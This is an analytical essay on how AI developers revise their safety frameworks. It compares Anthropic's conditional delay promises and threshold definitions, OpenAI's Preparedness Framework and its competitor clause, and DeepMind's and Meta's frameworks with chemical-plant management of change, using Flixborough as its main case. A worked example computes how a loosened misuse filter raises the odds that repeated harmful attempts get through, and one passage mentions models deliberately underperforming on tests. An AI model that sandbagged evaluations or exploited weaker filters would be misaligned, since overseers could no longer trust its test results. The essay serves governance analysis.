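Anthropic replaced it with three promises that depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research, but the promise to match a competitor's better safeguard isn't limited to those models.

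| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
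| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only when it is far ahead or when all its rivals are careful. Neither covers the situation that originally worried Anthropic, in which several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If he is right, the promise that depends on a large lead will seldom apply.

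Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely, because both promises require clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret projects, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. Without that evidence, neither promise applies. If two developers each promised to be careful only after the other had shown that it was, both could keep their promises without ever slowing down. Anthropic remains free to pause anyway, as it made explicit in April, but it would have to make that decision under pressure.

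### Defining the threshold while approaching it

Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow. "Doubling" means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, so a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

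Anthropic clarified this definition twice in under five months. In April 2026 it specified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of its researchers, which can double without doubling the pace. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace flat. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a flat trend gives less reason to expect. This reasoning is coherent, but it means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

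By then Anthropic was close to the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its August Risk Report. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures. In the example above, that would be about 76-fold growth in a year (9^1.97), compared with the 81-fold growth that meets the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. When the numbers are this close, small choices in the definition can determine whether the threshold counts as crossed.

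On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current models. A company trying to avoid its own limits would be unlikely to do this a day after saying that its newest model probably fell short, though crossing a threshold is much easier to admit when it no longer requires a pause. As Zinner notes, the filing promised further reports and said that Anthropic was still evaluating the implications.

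### Who reads the full Risk Report

Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted Risk Reports. Under Version 3.4, at least 200 employees receive them, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic explained that some facts are both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

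Anthropic relies on its staff readers to object if the public version leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions, which is one of the conditions for a compulsory outside review. The change reduces the number of people who can object, and since the minimum is fixed at 200, they may become a smaller share of the staff as the company grows. Vaughan's structural secrecy can arise in this way. Anthropic does have good reason to worry about leaks, though, and 200 readers are far more than most companies would allow.

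The requirement to disclose redactions partly makes up for this, because readers of the public report now learn that something is missing and, usually, roughly why.

### How Anthropic can amend its policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog.

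The weakest point is who decides on changes. The two people who propose them also approve the Risk Reports and decide whether development and deployment can proceed, so they know exactly which limit blocks which release. The board is a real second check, but it is also responsible for a company in a commercial race. The Trust has no direct stake in a launch, but the company only has to consult it.

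If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because competitors' models are just as dangerous, the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. But the board can amend the policy, including the rule that gives the Trust this veto, without the Trust's approval. The Trust's power to appoint board members makes an open conflict less likely, but appointing new members takes time, while an amendment can take effect the same day.

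Unlike a US nuclear operator changing a technical specification, Anthropic does not have to give any notice when it changes a threshold. It can loosen a threshold and release a model under the new one on the same day. The procedure is no slower for loosening a threshold than for tightening one.

Openness is the strength of Anthropic's revision process. The company keeps the old versions online and provides marked-up comparisons for most of its small updates, so anyone can compare the latest text with the original. Outsiders could not do this with the Shuttle's erosion limits. However, the record is thinnest for the biggest change, version 3.0. The changelog gives it two sentences and a link to the announcement explaining the company's thinking (Anthropic, 2026), with no marked-up comparison. A comparison might have been unreadable for a complete rewrite, but Anthropic could have provided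 a readable list of the promises it had dropped.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in four areas of risk, taking safeguards into account. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if it rated high or lower.

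The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, based on what a model can do before safeguards are applied. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework and now handles it through its usage rules. It also added research categories for dangers it could not yet measure well, such as a model deliberately doing badly on tests. As in the earlier version, OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

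The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

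Both OpenAI and Anthropic make some commitments depend on competitors. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has behaved badly, while Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. When competitors' conduct is unknown, which must be most of the time, OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter. Even so, OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions, and it can act without outside consent or a waiting period. It could also lower its standard in steps in response to a rival with poor safeguards, as long as it stayed slightly ahead of that rival.

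In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite with a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and with OpenAI's discovery that its Astra model was nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The new monitoring would increase OpenAI's use of computing power by about 20%. New information about danger prompted the revision, and at least part of it was strict and expensive.

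OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. On September 1 it was still using its existing framework, under which its *Path to Astra* declared Astra the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documentation that should precede further training, and said the company was working on a framework to codify them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a longer account of safeguards from research to release.

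OpenAI's practice therefore seems to have become stricter than its written rules. That is better than practice being laxer than the rules, but a company can abandon a practice described in a blog post more easily than a requirement in a framework. How OpenAI now organizes the work is also unclear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

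### Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind committed to pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Google DeepMind thus made its commitments conditional on competitors a year before Anthropic did. Its chief executive has also made the collective-action argument, according to Semafor.

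In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that it judged to pose a critical risk and could not make safer, and not to release any model that posed a high risk. But it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's would no longer be unique, and the threshold would move without anyone revising it. This dependence on competitors is harder to notice than an explicit conditional clause because it is part of a definition.

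### Moving the goalposts or admitting limits

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades developers. The Summer 2026 edition accused developers of "moving the goalposts". The panel can compare companies on a common scale, but its grades are opinions based mostly on what the companies choose to disclose. Critics have more evidence to use against a developer that logs every revision than against one that revises quietly or never makes a clear promise.

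The accusation is fair for Anthropic's evaluation interval, which the company doubled after missing it, and for the pause pledge, which it withdrew as its models approached the abilities that mattered most. It does not fit the new thresholds of 2024 and 2025 or the powers the Trust gained in April 2026. By the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, Anthropic's record shows some learning and some drift, but the one revision openly based on competitors loosened its commitments more than the stricter revisions tightened them.

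GovAI defends the change by arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make commitments it would not keep. If Anthropic would have broken the pledge under pressure, employees, customers and governments were relying on protection they did not have, and lawmakers may have thought regulation less urgent because of it. An admission that no company can guarantee safety alone is a better basis for policy.

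Anthropic's old pledge influenced its behavior partly because breaking it would have been embarrassing. The company now relies on public goals that it grades itself on, and it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. The results so far are respectable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early. A separate change log (Anthropic, 2026) also records a small loosening. The company had promised to update the public document describing its models' intended character within 90 days of a relevant internal change, but the 90 days now start only when it deploys a model trained on the new version.

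The collective-action argument has a similar weakness. One developer's pause does little if the others carry on regardless, but they may be influenced by it. Anthropic itself claimed in February that its original policy had led rivals to adopt similar frameworks, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies copy each other's responsible practices because they compete for staff. If one company's strict promise can raise its rivals' standards, withdrawing it can lower them again. The argument therefore supports conditional promises only to the extent that rivals would act the same whatever the company does.

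OpenAI has since made much the same case. The AI-assisted digest *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to agree on thresholds that no developer may pass without showing that its safeguards are adequate, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Anthropic had called in June for a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that the call was sincere and thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go "full speed ahead".

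Events later in the year count somewhat against that reading. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic took these steps without waiting for its competitors, nine months after saying that it could not commit to its stricter recommendations alone.

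Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly little. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI needs six more generations of models once it starts improving itself in earnest, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step.

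Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and Amodei hopes to formalize the voluntary steps over time. Anthropic can shorten or drop the 14-day wait without a board vote or a changelog entry until it writes the wait into its policy.

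## How does management of change work, and can it govern the relaxing of AI safeguards?

A developer can weaken a safeguard without changing any threshold in its published safety framework, for example when an engineer adjusts a misuse filter or a manager moves half the monitoring staff to another project. Chemical companies control similar changes through management of change, a process that requires review and approval before anyone alters equipment, procedures or limits. The classic example of why it is needed is the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, in eastern England.

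### A routine plumbing job

The Nypro plant at Flixborough made a raw material for nylon. Cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed under pressure at 155°C through six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the one before. On March 27, 1974, staff found it leaking from a crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. According to the official inquiry report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), managers met the next morning and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth directly to the sixth and restart. They considered the connection "a routine plumbing job".

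The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site measured 20 inches. The pipe also needed bends because the openings were at different heights, which nobody at the meeting had noticed. Engineers calculated that it could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would withstand the pressure. They did not calculate the effect of the bends, which put a thrust of about 38 tonnes on the flexible bellows at each end. The bellows manufacturer's guide clearly warned against such an arrangement without proper support, but nobody consulted it. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Workers finished the bypass by the evening of March 29.

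The bypass held for almost two months before it gave way on June 1. The escaping cyclohexane exploded, killing 28 people and damaging more than 1,800 houses. Calculations after the accident, summarized in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, showed that the bellows would probably fail at a pressure about 6% below the one that opened the plant's relief valves, so the valves could not protect the bypass. Staff had tested it for leaks at only slightly above working pressure. CCPS's *Flixborough Case History* (2005) notes that the British standard called for a test above the relief valves' setting. That test would probably have broken the pipe before it held any cyclohexane.

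*Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says a fire on a nearby pipe may have caused the rupture. The inquiry had rejected this explanation because it required a long chain of improbable events. In either case, Nypro was running its plant with a pipe of unknown strength.

The inquiry concluded that the staff had overlooked the danger because they wanted to resume production, and that they had not knowingly taken a risk. Vaughan later gave a similar account of NASA. Nypro had no adequate system for reviewing changes, but few companies had one in 1974, according to CCPS, an American industry body for chemical safety.

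### The US rule, step by step

In February 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) published *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, a safety rule for plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Paragraph (l) of the current text, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers management of change. It requires plants to have written procedures for settling the first five points below before any change. The right-hand column applies each requirement to the Flixborough bypass.

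| Requirement | What the plant must settle or do | What it could have meant at Flixborough |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why the change is technically sound | Calculations for a bent pipe with bellows |
| Effect on safety | How the change affects safety and health | A study of what would happen if the pipe broke |
| Procedures | Which operating instructions must change | A lower pressure limit during start-up |
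| Time period | How long the change is needed | A date for removing the bypass |
| Authorization | Who must approve it | The signature of a qualified mechanical engineer |
| Training | Inform and train affected staff and contractors before restart | A warning that the relief valves did not protect the bypass |
| Records | Update the plant's safety information and instructions | A proper drawing |

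A change large enough to alter the plant's safety information requires a second check, the pre-startup safety review. Before dangerous chemicals enter the equipment, someone must confirm that workers built it to the design, that adequate procedures are in place, that the plant completed the change review and that all the operators are trained. Because reviewers check the finished equipment, they can catch installation errors even when the design is good.

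Paragraph (l) doesn't say how much added risk is too much or who must sign off on a change, so the company decides. A nuclear operator has to take some changes to the NRC, but under paragraph (l) a chemical plant can approve all of its own. *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a companion article by the chemical engineer Mundy, describes how good companies fill these gaps. The people who assess the risk are sufficiently independent of whoever proposed the change, riskier changes go to more senior managers, and software stops a change from moving forward until the right person has signed.

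The rule partly addresses the risk that builds up through many small revisions. At least every five years, a team must redo the hazard analysis of the whole process to match the current plant. This can reveal dangers that arise from several modifications together, which a reviewer who sees one modification at a time could easily miss.

### Replacement in kind

OSHA's management-of-change rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. If a technician replaces a worn valve with one that meets the same specification, the plant need not review the change. Without this exemption, routine maintenance would overwhelm reviewers with paperwork.

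The exemption is also the easiest way around the review, because the people who want a change can decide that it isn't a change. OSHA (2006) confirmed that paragraph (l) did not require a plant to keep any proof when its maintenance manager had judged a repair to be a replacement in kind. The plant must still hold information about its equipment, but an inspector may have no list of exempted repairs to check. Honest mistakes are common too. *Replacement in Kind* (2020), by the insurer AXA XL, counts recognizing a change among the more basic problems of managing one.

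Substitutions that look trivial can go unreviewed. Laughland's *Practical experience with Management of Change reflecting upon incidents* (2018) lists a 2006 leak of ethylene, a flammable gas, at a plant where someone had replaced a filter with a strainer without a review. In a case from AIChE's *Manage Temporary Changes* (2012), workers in a hurry connected a pressure sensor with tubing that did not meet engineering standards. Nobody reviewed the tubing because everyone regarded it as temporary. About three years later it burst, and the resulting fire destroyed the plant.

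A substitute can do the same job as the original and still behave differently. In 1998 the CONDEA Vista company replaced the powdered catalyst it added to a reactor in Baltimore, aluminum chloride, with powdered aluminum, which formed the same catalyst inside the vessel. The new powder was denser, and some of it settled as sludge and blocked the outlet. Staff tried to clear the blockage with water and then steam. These reacted with the sludge, and the reactor exploded, injuring four people. *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the accident.

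In the bulletin's other case, which involved no replacement, a power cut at the Equilon refinery in Washington State left a large drum partly full of hot, tarry oil. About a day and a half later, the outside felt cool and the sensors showed 230°F, compared with 800°F for a normal full drum, so the supervisor and operators decided at a meeting that they could open it. The core was still hot, and the vapor that escaped caught fire and killed six people. Heat calculations would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but no engineer attended the meeting. A company team had recommended written instructions for partly filled drums after a similar problem in 1996, but nobody had finished them. The CSB concluded that companies should review departures from normal operation in the same way as changes to equipment.

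### Staff cuts and empty posts

Flixborough also shows how a company can weaken a safeguard without touching any equipment. Nypro's works engineer had left early in 1974, and nobody had replaced him. A colleague with an electrical background coordinated the department, and the managers above him were chemical engineers. Nypro had told its staff to call an outside engineer, J. F. Hughes, if they ran into difficulty, but nobody called him about the cracked reactor, probably because nobody saw a difficulty. Hughes told the inquiry that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors first. That would have kept the plant shut for several days, and the inquiry thought someone would probably have noticed at least some of the problems with the bypass in that time.

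An organizational change review applies the same questions to staffing changes. Before a company cuts a team, moves it or leaves a post empty, it lists the affected safety duties and names someone with the competence and time to take over each one. Unfinished safety tasks also need a new owner. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, advises senior leaders to take part personally in assessing how a proposed budget cut would affect safety.

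Industry reviews organizational changes less well than changes to equipment. Laughland, a safety consultant, writes that companies often leave them to the personnel department and forget simple checks such as handing over open safety tasks. Mundy writes that these changes are hard to manage partly because people can resign at any time and a company can't measure all of their competence. Paragraph (l) does not list staffing among the changes it covers, but it would cover a staff cut that altered operating procedures.

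This may be the easiest part for AI developers to adopt, since it requires no new science. Outsiders still disagree with OpenAI about whether it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. A review of the reorganization would have produced a list of who took over each of the team's duties, and OpenAI could have published it to settle much of the dispute.

### How often accidents follow a poorly managed change

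Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, reviewed 68 completed CSB investigations and found problems with process changes in 34% of them, or about 23 accidents. He counted normalization of deviance as an issue in 18%. Problems with changes were involved in 11 of the 28 accidents at processes under OSHA's rule (39%), leaving 12 of the other 40 (30%). The difference could easily be chance, but there is no evidence in these figures that a legal duty to review changes has made such problems rare.

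*The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident* (Piong, Chin and colleagues, 2017) reports a much lower figure of 9.1%, based on 630 accidents between 1990 and 2015 from American, European and Japanese databases. Much of the gap arises because this is a share of causes rather than accidents. The paper found 149 failures of change management among 1,633 causes, or about 2.6 causes per accident. If no accident involved more than one of these failures, they contributed to 149 of the 630 accidents, or about 24%. The paper also repeats another paper's claim that such failures lie behind 80% of large accidents, which looks far too high compared with either percentage.

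The events that preceded the 149 cases suggest where reviews fail. Of these cases, 68 followed planned changes, such as those meant to raise output, and 46 followed breakdowns, when staff were in a hurry to restart. Temporary changes preceded 15 cases and organizational changes preceded 8. The count for organizational changes may be low because investigators seldom look for a reorganization as a cause.

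Europe's official accident database shows most clearly how much the numbers depend on the people who fill in the forms. Laughland searched 891 reports and found only four that explicitly blamed change management. He did not believe the result and thought the entries were generally poor. In those four cases, nobody had carried out a change review. OSHA's inspections of American refineries from 2007 to 2011 also found plants without a working system. Inspectors issued 92 citations under paragraph (l), including 39 for failing to set up a procedure or put it into practice.

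Poor change management ranks lower in some counts of incident causes. Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021), in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, studied 79 incidents, and change management was not among the nine most significant factors. But they scored only the top five factors for each group of incidents, so a factor that always came sixth would have scored nothing. Paragraph (l), which covers management of change, was still among the five parts of OSHA's rule that inspectors cited most often. Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Reports to Insights*, classified 81 more recent incidents and most often blamed poorly maintained equipment and human or organizational factors. These categories can overlap. An investigator could correctly put the Flixborough bypass under change management, design or human factors. Baybutt found an average of five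 issues per accident, according to Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*.

None of these counts shows how many accidents a review prevents, because they leave out the changes that went well. Suppose half of all accidents caused by changes followed an unreviewed change. If companies skip the review for 10% of changes, an unreviewed change is nine times as likely to cause an accident as a reviewed one: (0.5 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.9) = 9. If they skip it for half of all changes, the two are equally likely to cause one. The accident reports would look identical in both cases. Hindsight adds to the problem, because a missing review seems an obvious cause once a pipe has burst. The US National Academies consider hindsight a critical issue when an investigation looks only at the accident itself.

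A better study would follow similar plants, some with strict reviews and some with lax ones, count all their changes and compare their leaks and fires. Until someone can point to such a comparison, the case for management of change rests mainly on accidents like Flixborough, where a competent reviewer with a manual would probably have stopped the work. These accidents are good evidence that reviews can prevent disasters, but they don't show how often reviews do.

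### A hypothetical: loosening a misuse filter

Suppose a developer's AI model receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of which seek help with something seriously harmful. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A filter blocks requests that look dangerous. Customers complain that it also blocks harmless ones, so the product team proposes a looser setting.

| Per day | Current filter | Looser filter |
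|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful requests missed, out of 100 | 5 | 12 |
| All errors | 50,005 | 20,012 |
| Share of requests handled correctly | 99.50% | 99.80% |

The filter's overall accuracy improves even though it misses 2.4 times as many harmful requests. A team that reported only accuracy could describe the change as an upgrade, or as a replacement in kind. The developer therefore needs a rule requiring review of any change in what a safeguard lets through.

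**Technical basis.** The product team has to explain why the filter blocks so many harmless requests and what else it considered. Mundy describes failing to study all the options at the start as a common mistake. An obvious alternative here is to have a slower, more accurate model recheck every blocked request and release the harmless ones, which is feasible because the current filter blocks only about 0.5% of traffic. That might remove most of the wrongful blocks while adding fewer misses than relaxing the filter would.

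The team must also show how it arrived at the 12. Misses can't be counted directly in live traffic, because the filter doesn't flag the requests it misses. If the team tested 100 known harmful prompts and the filter missed 12, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%. Estimating it to within about two percentage points would take roughly 1,000 prompts.

**Effect on safety.** The developer would avoid about 4,300 wrongful blocks for each additional harmful request that got through (30,000 ÷ 7). That might be a good trade-off if the harm is a crude scam email, but a terrible one if it is help with a biological weapon, so the reviewers need to know which kinds of request make up the extra seven. They should also consider people who keep trying. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting past the current filter at least once (1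 − 0.95^10), and a 72% chance with the looser filter (1 − 0.88^10).

**Procedures and time period.** Other safeguards may depend on the filter, just as the relief valves at Flixborough depended on the pipes holding until the valves opened. For example, if the developer suspends accounts after three blocked requests, a looser filter will lead to fewer suspensions, and staff will need a new suspension rule. The approval should last 30 days, after which the old setting returns unless the reviewers renew the approval.

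**Authorization.** The head of the product team proposes the change, and the head of safeguards, who has no sales target, decides whether to approve it. The CSB recommends matching the level of approval to the risk. Misses would be more than double those at the original setting, so a senior risk committee should also have to approve the change.

**Training and records.** The people who monitor conversations, answer abuse reports and test the model from outside need to know about the change before it takes effect. The developer must also correct any safety case or risk assessment that assumed a 5% miss rate.

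**Check before restart.** An engineer runs the looser filter alongside the current one for several days, recording its decisions without acting on them. Someone confirms that the live system uses the setting the reviewers approved, and that staff can restore the old one within minutes. Developers often release software to 1% of users first, which would quickly show whether the looser filter wrongly blocks fewer requests. It would show almost nothing about how often the filter misses harmful requests, because that group would send only about one a day.

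**Monitoring and reversal.** The developer should test the filter every week with 1,000 fresh harmful prompts and have a stronger model recheck any live requests that the filter only narrowly allowed. Reading a random sample of conversations won't work, since only about one in 830,000 allowed requests would be a miss. The old setting should return automatically if the filter misses more than 150 of the 1,000 prompts. A filter with a true miss rate of 12% would very rarely exceed that limit by chance, while one with a rate of 18% almost certainly would. A confirmed case of serious harm or a breakdown in the monitoring should also trigger the return, and the engineer on duty should be able to order it without asking anyone.

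Given these numbers, the reviewers should probably send the proposal back and ask the team to try rechecking blocked requests first. Even if they had approved the proposal, the review would have been useful because someone would have had to look at the second row of the table.

### Where the transfer is hard

AI developers change their models, filters and instructions far more often than a chemical plant changes its pipes, so a full review of each change would be unworkable. Laughland reports that staff at chemical companies already regard reviews with signatures from several departments as bureaucracy, and he fears that they will find shortcuts. He suggests a short form for small changes and a long one for the rest. An AI developer could record a tighter filter without further approval, use the short form for settings within a range it had already tested, and keep the long form for any change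 that lets more through. It would also need a fast procedure for emergencies, with a full review soon afterwards, as Mundy describes at some chemical plants.

"In kind" has no clear meaning for a retrained model. A valve's specification can state its material, size and pressure rating, and an engineer can check a new valve against it. The closest equivalent for a model is a set of test scores, but a retrained model can match every old score and still behave differently in untested situations, much as CONDEA Vista's new powder formed the right catalyst and then settled in the reactor. A filter can also protect less well even if its settings stay the same, because the new model behind it can give more dangerous help to users who get past it. The safest rule is never to count a retrained model as a replacement in kind. The exemption would then cover only cases such as moving an identical model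 to identical hardware.

The effects are also harder to predict. An engineer at Flixborough could have calculated the force on the bellows or opened the manufacturer's guide. AI developers have no such guide for most changes to a model, so they have to rely more on monitoring and on quickly restoring the old setting. But restoring it can't take back instructions that someone has already received. A trial period without incident is also weak evidence of safety, since the Flixborough bypass lasted almost two months and the temporary tubing about three years.

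A multidisciplinary team is more likely to catch a dangerous change, but it can still miss one. The Flixborough reactor cracked because of an earlier change, when staff sprayed small leaks with cooling water containing nitrates, which slowly attacked the steel. Mundy is not certain that even a formal review would have caught this. The review would have needed a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew what nitrates do to steel. An AI developer may similarly need both someone who understands the filter and someone who understands, for example, how people make weapons.

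Developers' published frameworks mostly tie reviews to new models, not to each adjustment of a safeguard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to management of change in a clause that lets the company lower its requirements when a rival's safeguards are weaker. The clause's conditions roughly match the management of change requirements to state the technical basis, assess the effect on safety and inform people, but it has no expiry date and no trigger for restoring the old requirement. It also covers only changes to the requirements themselves, so it would not apply if OpenAI loosened a filter and judged the remaining safeguards still sufficient. Outsiders might never learn of such a change.

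## Does having to justify a relaxation in writing change the decision?

Under management of change, an engineer must state the technical basis for a change before making it. The same requirement can apply to any decision to relax a safeguard or a threshold. The person who wants the relaxation writes down why the organization was originally cautious and what it has since learned that makes less caution reasonable. If it has learned nothing and is simply behind schedule, most people will hesitate to sign the justification, and anyone who reads the file later can see what was missing.

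Writing alone doesn't change the decision. NASA and Thiokol wrote a great deal about the O-rings and kept flying. A useful justification would have tied permission to fly to its basis, the engineers' calculation of the most rubber a jet of gas could remove from a ring. That permission would have lapsed in April 1985, when a ring lost nearly twice that much, and someone would have had to argue for new permission.

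### Experiments on accountability

Expecting to explain a judgment makes people think harder and more self-critically only under some kinds of accountability, according to the standard review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached the judgment than in a particular result.

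In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, the effect of having to justify a decision depended on when participants were told about it. They read the evidence in a murder case, and those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Telling participants before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict removed this bias, but telling them afterward did not.

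In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people who knew their audience's political views shifted their stated opinions toward those views, while people who didn't know them considered more sides of the issue. Those who had already committed to an opinion mostly produced more arguments for it.

Later work complicates the advice to judge people on their reasoning instead of their results. Welton Chang and colleagues, in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and both did better than those held accountable for neither. But forecasters learn within months whether they were right, while a developer that relaxes a safeguard against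 a rare catastrophe may go years without finding out, so in practice people can judge only its reasoning.

A published justification meets some of these conditions, because a developer with a standing duty to publish its reasons knows in advance that it will have to explain itself. However, the writer can easily guess that the public wants reassurance and that colleagues want the launch, and few outsiders have enough information to object. If the writing starts after the decision, the 1989 result suggests that it will mainly produce better arguments for what the company has already done. But these experiments tested individuals in short tasks or forecasting tournaments, whereas several people, including a lawyer, usually work on a company's justification.

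### Explanations with nothing in them

Corporate governance offers a larger and less artificial test. Since the 1990s, British listed companies have had to either follow a code of good practice, which covers matters such as independent directors, or explain why they don't. Many other European countries adopted the same "comply or explain" rule.

The explanations were often poor. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, in *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), found that compliance among large companies rose between 1998 and 2004, but that companies departing from the code frequently gave standard, uninformative reasons. The European Commission reported in a 2011 consultation paper that over 60% of departures across the countries it had studied lacked a sufficient explanation. Some companies merely announced the departure.

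Arcot and Bruno also found, in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than all the others, including those that complied fully. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may write better explanations. Still, it suggests the explanations contained information shareholders could have used. The rule relied on shareholders to read them and object, which they seldom did.

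An AI developer's explanation is harder to judge than a British company's, because the developer is explaining a change to its own rule. The British company is departing from a code that somebody else wrote, so readers can compare its conduct with the code and with the conduct of hundreds of other firms.

### What the law requires

California law and an EU code of practice both call for written reasons when a developer changes its safety framework. California's *SB 53*, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary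 way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and with revenue above $500 million | Developers that sign the code, for their most capable models |
| What triggers the duty | A "material modification", which the law does not define | Any update to the framework |
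| What they must write | A justification | A changelog that describes how and why the framework changed |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | Five business days after confirming the update |
| Who reads it | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the AI Act itself |

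New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be similar to the California law, takes effect in January 2027. It carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

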